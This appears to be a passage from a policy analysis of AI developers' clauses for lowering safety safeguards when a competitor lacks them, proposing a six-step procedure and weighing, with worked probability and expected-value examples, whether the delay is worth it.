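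OpenAI's default needs fewer assumptions. Keeping safeguards that later prove unnecessary takes money and time, but the company can still develop and sell its models, except at the Critical level, where it must halt development until it has adequate safeguards. But the default doesn't apply to ordinary release decisions under section 4.2.

Anthropic's commitments would be more useful if companies could verify each other's safety measures. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), calls for every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. If all of Anthropic's competitors gave evaluators this access, Anthropic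 might obtain the strong evidence that its second commitment requires.

### From first report to decision

A careful developer would go through six steps before and after lowering a safeguard. Existing policies contain some of them.

| Step | What the developer would do | OpenAI, section 4.3 | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corroboration | Find separate evidence for each of the five claims | Required, but with no method | Required before its duties to delay or catch up apply |
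| The competitor's answer | Put the findings to the rival and set a deadline | Not included | Not included |
| Outside confirmation | Have someone with no stake in the result check it | Not included, though OpenAI's advisory group may ask for an opinion | Compulsory only in certain cases |
| Public notice | Explain the finding before acting on it | Acknowledgement required, with no deadline | Comparison required if the company relies on marginal risk |
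| Limited adjustment | Change as little as possible | One capability area only, and still more protective than the rival | A "strong attempt" to avoid significantly more risk from lasting changes |
| Reversal | Restore the safeguard if the facts change | Implied, with no deadline | Regular reports must discuss changes in safeguards |

The developer should look for evidence that would be very different if the claim about the competitor were false. Testing a released model directly is usually much better than hearing another rumour. Suppose a test comes back positive 90% of the time when the claim is true and 3% of the time when it is false. A positive result would then raise the probability of the claim from 10% to 77%, and a second positive result from an independent, equally accurate test would raise it to 99%. Before testing, the developer should write down its starting probability, its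 definition of comparable safeguards and the probability it will require, so that it can't weaken the requirement afterwards.

A developer could ask its rival about the claim and give it about two weeks to respond, passing the questions through an independent third party to reduce the risk under competition law. For comparison, security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A bare denial would prove little, since a company would probably deny the claim whether or not it was true. Test results, or an offer to let an outsider examine the system, would be real evidence. In the case of Grok 4, an adviser to xAI disclosed in a reply that the company had run tests it had not published. The rival might also fix the problem, which would be the best outcome overall, though not for a developer that hopes to save money.

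No government testing institute is known to offer outside confirmation that a competitor's system is comparable and lacks comparable safeguards, but private assessors are getting closer to being able to. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announces a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's rules for the pilot cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. METR also has employee-like access at Anthropic, so it now works inside two direct competitors.

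This doesn't yet amount to a comparison, because each company agreed to let METR examine that company's own risks, not to help a rival invoke a clause. Access also doesn't guarantee a clear answer. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR reported that much of the secret evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. A confirming body could at least follow METR's example and publish its conclusion with a list of the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

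Thezvi thinks OpenAI should have to publicly name the other company and explain exactly what it is doing that OpenAI promised not to do, and why this raises the risk so much. This would give the accused company a chance to correct mistakes, and might shame it into improving. The developer should also publish where its evidence came from and how sure it is, so that other companies don't mistake a repeated rumour for a new finding. It would have to leave out details that could help attackers use the rival's model.

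The developer should lower only the safeguard that the rival lacks, and only for the kind of danger concerned. A rival's weak filters don't justify relaxing the monitoring of the developer's own agents. The developer should also rule out changes that it can't undo. If it publishes a model's weights because a rival has done so, and then discovers that the rival's model was much less capable, it can't get the weights back.

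OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival implies that it would restore its safeguards if the rival improved, but the clause doesn't say how often OpenAI must check. An expiry date would solve this. If an adjustment lapsed after 90 days, the safeguards would return unless the developer proved its case again. The missile build-up and the Manhattan Project had no such date, and both continued through momentum.

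OpenAI could add the missing steps fairly easily because it is already rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, it still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Whether the procedure is too slow

The procedure would take eight weeks if it allowed one week to find corroborating evidence, two for the rival to answer, four for an outside check and one for public notice. Developers release new models every few months, so a rival's safeguards may change before the procedure ends. Meanwhile, a careful company pays for protections that may be preventing very little harm if the finding is right.

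The harm from waiting is easy to compare with the harm from a mistake. Suppose an adjustment would last a year, *C* is nine times *B*, and both build up evenly over the year. Suppose also that the developer is 75% sure of its finding, and that an outside check after eight weeks always gives the right answer.

| Choice | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Relax at once and never check | A loss of 1.5*B* |
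| Relax at once, and restore the safeguards after eight weeks if the check finds a mistake | A gain of 0.40*B* |
| Wait eight weeks, and relax only if the check confirms the finding | A gain of 0.63*B* |

Waiting gives the best result, even though it loses eight weeks of savings. Relaxing first and checking later is better only when the developer is more than 90% sure, the same threshold as before. This comparison makes early relaxation look better than it is, because it assumes that the harm stops when the safeguards return. The harm would continue if someone stole the model or learned how to make a weapon during those eight weeks. On the other hand, real checks sometimes give the wrong answer, which makes waiting somewhat less valuable than the table suggests.

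The developer can also shorten the wait by asking the rival for an answer while the outside check is under way. Official testers needed only a week to assess Kimi K3's cyber abilities. Checks that need inside access would take longer, but they cover the areas where an outsider's first impression is least reliable.

If the adjustment would release an urgently needed defensive tool, the developer could often give the tool to vetted defenders first, without lowering the safeguards for everyone else.

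The high bar for proof should apply only to decisions that reduce protection, so it does not delay a response to danger. A developer that is only 25% sure a rival has released a dangerous model without safeguards has good reason to warn the authorities, help likely targets prepare and check its own protections. If the warning turns out to be wrong, relatively little will have been lost by taking these precautions.

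The more serious worry is that companies would avoid a demanding procedure altogether. A developer that finds a competitor clause too slow can rewrite its framework or let the rival's conduct influence an ordinary release decision. Anthropic rewrote its framework without having used its earlier clause. Thezvi also warns that a clause like OpenAI's is easy to use as an excuse when it doesn't apply, especially if the competitor is well behind. Fixed deadlines would give companies less reason to avoid the procedure, and requiring the same steps for any rewrite or release decision that relies on a competitor would leave fewer ways around it.
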